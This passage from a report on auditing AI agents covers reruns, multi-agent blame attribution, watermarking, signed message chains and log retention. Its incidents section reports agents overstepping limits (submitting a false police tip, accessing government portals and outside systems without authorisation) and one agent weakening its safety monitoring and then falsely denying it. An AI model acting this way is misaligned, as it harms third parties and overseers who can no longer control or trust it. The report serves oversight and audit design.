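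Rerunning a decision with edited inputs shows how the agent tends to behave in such a situation, which is not quite the same as what caused the original decision. The test may need to edit several inputs together if the decision depended on more than one, or if documents were duplicated. The reruns have to use the same model, because a newer version may give an approval more weight.

### Verifying a record and reproducing a decision

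Verifying a record's hashes and signatures is much easier than establishing whether its stated sources and reasons shaped the decision, since the auditor needs only the exact bytes, the keys and the rules of the format. Ozturk and Aydiner had two programs, written in different programming languages, check two invented records, and the programs agreed on all six checks for each. Their own organisation wrote both programs, so the test shows only that the checks are repeatable on those two records.

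Reproducing a decision requires the model, its settings, the software around it and everything the agent read. A provider may retire the model within a year or two, while the company has to keep its payment records for ten. Once the model is retired, an auditor can still verify that the agent cited the bank's statement, but can no longer rerun the agent without the statement to see whether the decision changes. A company that wants to know whether its agent relies on the evidence it cites has to run these tests while the model is still in service and store the results with the records.

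## What long and multi-agent decisions leave unrecorded

So far in this report, the purchasing agent has worked alone for one company and finished in a few steps. An auditor can store everything such an agent read and rerun the decision. That becomes much harder when a task takes hundreds of steps, when several agents share it, or when it depends on something an agent saved months earlier.

Length causes trouble even with a single agent, because any step may depend on any earlier one. A run of *n* steps contains

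*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs of steps that could be linked, which is 190 pairs for 20 steps and almost half a million for 1,000. Nian and colleagues point out that a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so an auditor has to infer the links. If the agent opened 40 e-mails before it paid, the log lists all 40, and the account number may appear in three of them.

The same problem can arise over months when an agent has memory. Suppose the agent noted in March that the supplier had changed banks, and it pays the new account in November. If the company deletes its logs after six months, it still has the note but not the e-mail the note was based on. Several people may also share an agent's memory. Nian and colleagues cite work showing that material saved for one user can be reused in another user's task, even without an attacker. The agent might then treat a manager's approval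 of one clerk's payment as support for a different clerk's payment.

### Three agents at two firms

Suppose the buyer splits the work between two agents. An intake agent reads the e-mail and writes a short summary that includes the account number. The purchasing agent sees only the summary. It sends the summary to the supplier's billing agent and asks whether the invoice is correct. The invoice is a copy of a real one, with the account number changed to a fraudster's. The billing agent finds the invoice number and the amount in the supplier's books and replies "Confirmed", and the purchasing agent pays.

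Each agent keeps an accurate record of its own work, but most of what an investigator wants to know depends on more than one agent.

| Question | Records an auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Did the account number that the buyer paid come only from the e-mail? | Intake and purchasing agents |
| Did the billing agent receive the request as the purchasing agent sent it? | Purchasing and billing agents |
| Did "Confirmed" cover the account number that the buyer then paid? | Purchasing and billing agents |
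| Had anyone checked that number before the payment? | All three |
| Would the purchasing agent have paid without the reply? | All three are not enough, and the auditor has to rerun the decision |

If the billing agent had also compared the account number and found it correct, the buyer's files would contain the same request and the same one-word reply. An auditor therefore can't tell from the buyer's records, however complete, what the reply covered. The auditor may be able to tell from both firms' records together, but only if the two sets can be matched. If the buyer logs the request as number 5521, the supplier logs it as 88-B, and their clocks differ by a minute, the auditor may not be able to tell which of thirty requests belongs to which payment. A shared identifier would solve this, provided the supplier is willing to hand over its log.

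### When every agent erred a little

The intake agent didn't mention that the account number was new. The purchasing agent asked a vague question, and the billing agent confirmed the invoice without stating what it had checked. If correcting any one of these mistakes would have stopped the payment, all three were necessary for the loss, and blaming only one agent is arbitrary. But the purchasing agent might have paid regardless of the reply, in which case the billing agent's mistake didn't contribute to the loss, even though it was just as careless.

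Nian and colleagues suggest that when an outcome arises from joint behaviour, an auditor should look for the responsible part of the network of interactions rather than a single chain of delegation. Reruns can help find it, but the number of runs grows quickly with the number of agents. Three agents, each either corrected or left as it was, give 2³ = 8 combinations, or 240 runs at 30 runs per combination. Ten agents give 1,024 combinations and 30,720 runs. The buyer also can't rerun the supplier's agent without the supplier's help.

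Two firms that trade regularly could avoid much of this by agreeing beforehand what a confirmation covers and who bears the loss if it is wrong, though the agreement wouldn't show which agent caused a bad payment.

### Recovering authorship from the text alone

Sometimes an auditor has no logs, for example because someone pasted the agents' output into a report. For such cases, *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing (IET), which statistically marks each agent's text as the agent writes it.

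IET gives every agent a secret key that nudges some of its model's token probabilities up and others down. Which tokens the key favours also depends on the tokens just before, so a reader sees no pattern. The auditor has a register of all the keys. For each agent *a*, the auditor's software gives token number *j* a score *x*ⱼ(*a*) that tends to be higher if that agent's key favoured the token. It then averages the scores over a window of *w* tokens that starts at position *t*:

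*f*(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) Σⱼ *x*ⱼ(*a*), for *j* from *t* to *t* + *w* − 1.

The average is positive for the agent that wrote the passage and close to zero for the others. When a different agent's average becomes the highest, the author has probably changed. A window of 64 tokens worked best among the five widths tried.

In IET's authorship test, teams of four to six agents running on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worked in three arrangements, with 484 samples for each combination of team size and arrangement. IET assigned 82 to 87 per cent of the tokens to the right agent. Two older watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, also did well, with the better one reaching 79 to 84 per cent. Language models that guessed which agent wrote each token from the wording alone stayed below 33 per cent.

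In the other test, a language model read transcripts of failed runs and had to name the agent responsible for each failure. The runs came from the Who&When benchmark, which labels each failure with one responsible agent and one decisive step. The model read each transcript in one of three ways.

| How the model read the transcript | Agents' names intact | Names removed | Names removed, IET used |
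|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 54% | 4% | 24% |
| Step by step | 35% | 0% | 22% |
| Narrowing it down by halves | 44% | 0% | 22% |

IET's accuracy was over 80 per cent at identifying who wrote a passage but under 25 per cent at identifying whose mistake ruined the task. Missing names don't explain the difference, because the auditor had no names in either test. The second task is harder, and the model often got it wrong even with all the names in place. Comparing IET with zero also makes it look better than it is, because a method that has to name an agent can hardly be right when the transcript calls every agent "Agent". In a run with four agents, a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. IET also did little to help the model find the decisive step, which the model located in 4 to 15 per cent of cases with IET and 3 to 10 per cent without it.

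The mark survives ordinary handling fairly well. Replacing names and e-mail addresses with placeholders barely changed the authorship results. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered them by five to six percentage points, as did replacing a tenth of the segments with unmarked text. On 100 arithmetic and 100 school mathematics problems, the mark made no detectable difference to the agents' answers. But Nian, Cao and colleagues assume that every agent applies its mark honestly, and they leave deliberate removal and forgery out of scope. The method also has to change the model's token probabilities, so a company that rents a closed model would need its provider to do it.

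*TRACE* (2026) raises a more basic objection to marking an agent's words, which is that agent logs usually keep the actions and their arguments but lose the exact tokens. An agent also often has only one sensible action to choose. An account number leaves no room for a mark, because changing a digit would send the money elsewhere. *TRACE* is part of a line of work that puts the mark in the agent's choice of actions instead. IET therefore seems better suited to the intake agent's summary than to the payment order.

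### Signed messages between agents

If the agents can attach signatures to their messages, an auditor doesn't have to rely on statistics. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, argue that people increasingly depend on information that has passed through several agents, and that technical systems should record its provenance. One way to build such a system is a signed chain, in which each agent signs its message together with a hash of the signed message it received. If *m*ᵢ is message number *i* and *s*ᵢ its signature, then

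*s*ᵢ = Sign(*m*ᵢ ‖ *H*(*m*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *s*ᵢ₋₁)),

where each agent signs with its own key.

In the invoice case, the purchasing agent's request would contain the hash of the intake agent's signed summary, and the billing agent's reply would contain the hash of the request. An auditor could then match the two firms' records even if their clocks and numbering differed. The supplier could not plausibly deny that its agent had answered a request containing the fraudster's account number, unless someone had stolen its key.

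But a signature under "Confirmed" doesn't show what the billing agent checked. The reply would need a separate field for that, such as "checked: invoice number and amount". The chain also shows only that an agent received a message, not that the agent relied on it.

Marchal and colleagues define epistemic agents, analyze their risks, and propose a framework for trusting them and a set of standards, but they report no experiments. It remains untested whether signed chains would stay useful when an agent condenses twenty messages into one, whether competing firms would accept each other's keys, and whether anyone who received a long chain would check it.

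### Records that nobody read

In several incidents in 2026, agents did harm that nobody knew about, even though a record existed. The people who needed the record hadn't looked at it.

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police then searched the site's records and found the tip, which had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

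The Australian case involved a second delay, between finding the record and telling the government. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises because its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, during internal training and evaluation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on OpenAI's account and press reports, gives the dates. An agent reached the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August while reviewing older activity, and e-mailed a public government inbox on 10 September. The evidence therefore went unread for about two months, and OpenAI took almost four more weeks to tell the government.

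The two sides' accounts also differed on what the agent had done. The prime minister said it had written files to an internal server. OpenAI's account did not corroborate this, and a forensic investigation was still under way, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026). An investigator would have to compare OpenAI's transcripts with the server's logs, much as in the invoice case.

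Even a deliberate search for incidents can miss some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems during security tests. The search missed a group of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January. In all four, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. An auditor who believed that statement in the transcript would have concluded that no real system was affected.

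False reports by an agent are a different problem from records that nobody reads. ABC News reported in October 2026 that, according to OpenAI, one of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so. To guard against such denials, a company needs a record that the agent can't write to or switch off. More logging does little for unread records, which call for staff, search tools and deadlines for telling those affected.

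### What it costs to record more

Storing records is much easier than reading them. At the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, a million events take up about half a gigabyte. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 77 working years. The wider search found no other incident of similar severity, but it relied on the software to pick out the right transcripts and on Claude to judge the work of other Claude models.

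More complete logs also contain more information that other people want kept private. An intake agent that reads a whole mailbox may copy a message about an employee's illness into its record. The billing agent's look-up may show what the supplier charges other customers, which is a good reason not to give the buyer a record of that look-up. A manager can use a log of every instruction a clerk gave the agent to see how fast the clerk works and how often they make mistakes.

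Openness can also create security risks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) doesn't name the organisations whose websites Claude misused, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It gives less detail about each case for the same reason. That seems sensible, but it means outsiders can't compare most of Anthropic's descriptions with the organisations' own records.

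Some agents would escape even a strict duty to keep records. The fraudster may have written the forged e-mail with an openly available model on a private computer, where no company operates the agent or stores its output. The only traces would then be at the e-mail provider and at the bank where the fraudster opened the account. A central register of agents would miss this one, while its operator could watch all the honest companies. Requiring more records is therefore easier to justify for actions that pass through a bank or a government website, where somebody can enforce the rule, than for everything an agent does.

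### Keeping less

A company can limit these costs in three main ways, each of which takes something away from a later audit.

| Measure | What the company does | What an auditor may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Removes or masks sensitive values | The values, and the links between steps that used them |
| Selective disclosure | Keeps the full record but reveals only some fields | Facts in fields that the auditor didn't know to ask for |
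| Risk-based retention | Keeps records of risky actions for longer or in more detail | Minor actions that later turn out to matter |

*TraceCompiler* (2026) shows how redaction can hide links between an agent's steps. Its logs come from AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, and mask the access tokens that an app issues when an agent logs in. Passing on these tokens was the main way one step depended on another, so matching values across steps could not reveal these links. The researchers recovered 563 links from 168 runs by replaying the runs in the simulator, which returns the same results every time. A company can't use this method on real actions such as last year's bank transfers, because it can't replay them.

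It could instead replace each account number with a hash that depends on a secret key, so the same number always gets the same placeholder. An auditor could then see, without learning the number, that the buyer paid the account named in the e-mail. But anyone with the log could also see which other payments went to that account.

Selective disclosure relies on the salted hashes described earlier. The supplier could reveal which fields its billing agent had checked, keep its prices hidden, and still let an auditor verify that the revealed part belongs to the sealed record. But if it revealed only the reply, the auditor would know no more than the buyer. The two firms would do better to agree in advance which fields each must reveal in a dispute. Selective disclosure also doesn't protect the data from someone who breaks into the supplier's systems, since the supplier still has to store everything.

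With risk-based retention, the company might keep every record of payments above 1,000 euros and a random 5 per cent of the rest. If a fraudster sends 50 invoices for 90 euros each, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

That is probably enough to reveal that something is wrong. However, the sample would contain only two or three of the 50 payments on average, so the company couldn't reconstruct the others from its agent's records. If a supplier disputed a small payment, there would be only a one in twenty chance that the sample included it.

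How long transcripts are kept also matters. If OpenAI had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, it would have had nothing to review in August. Deletion after six months, the minimum retention period in the EU's 2024 text, would have removed the transcript of Anthropic's January incident before anyone found it.

A fixed retention period also works badly for agents with memories, because an old claim can lead to a new payment at any time. The company could keep the March e-mail for as long as the agent's note about the supplier's new bank remains in use, even if that means keeping personal data for years. Or it could delete the note along with the e-mail, and the agent would have to ask for the account number again.
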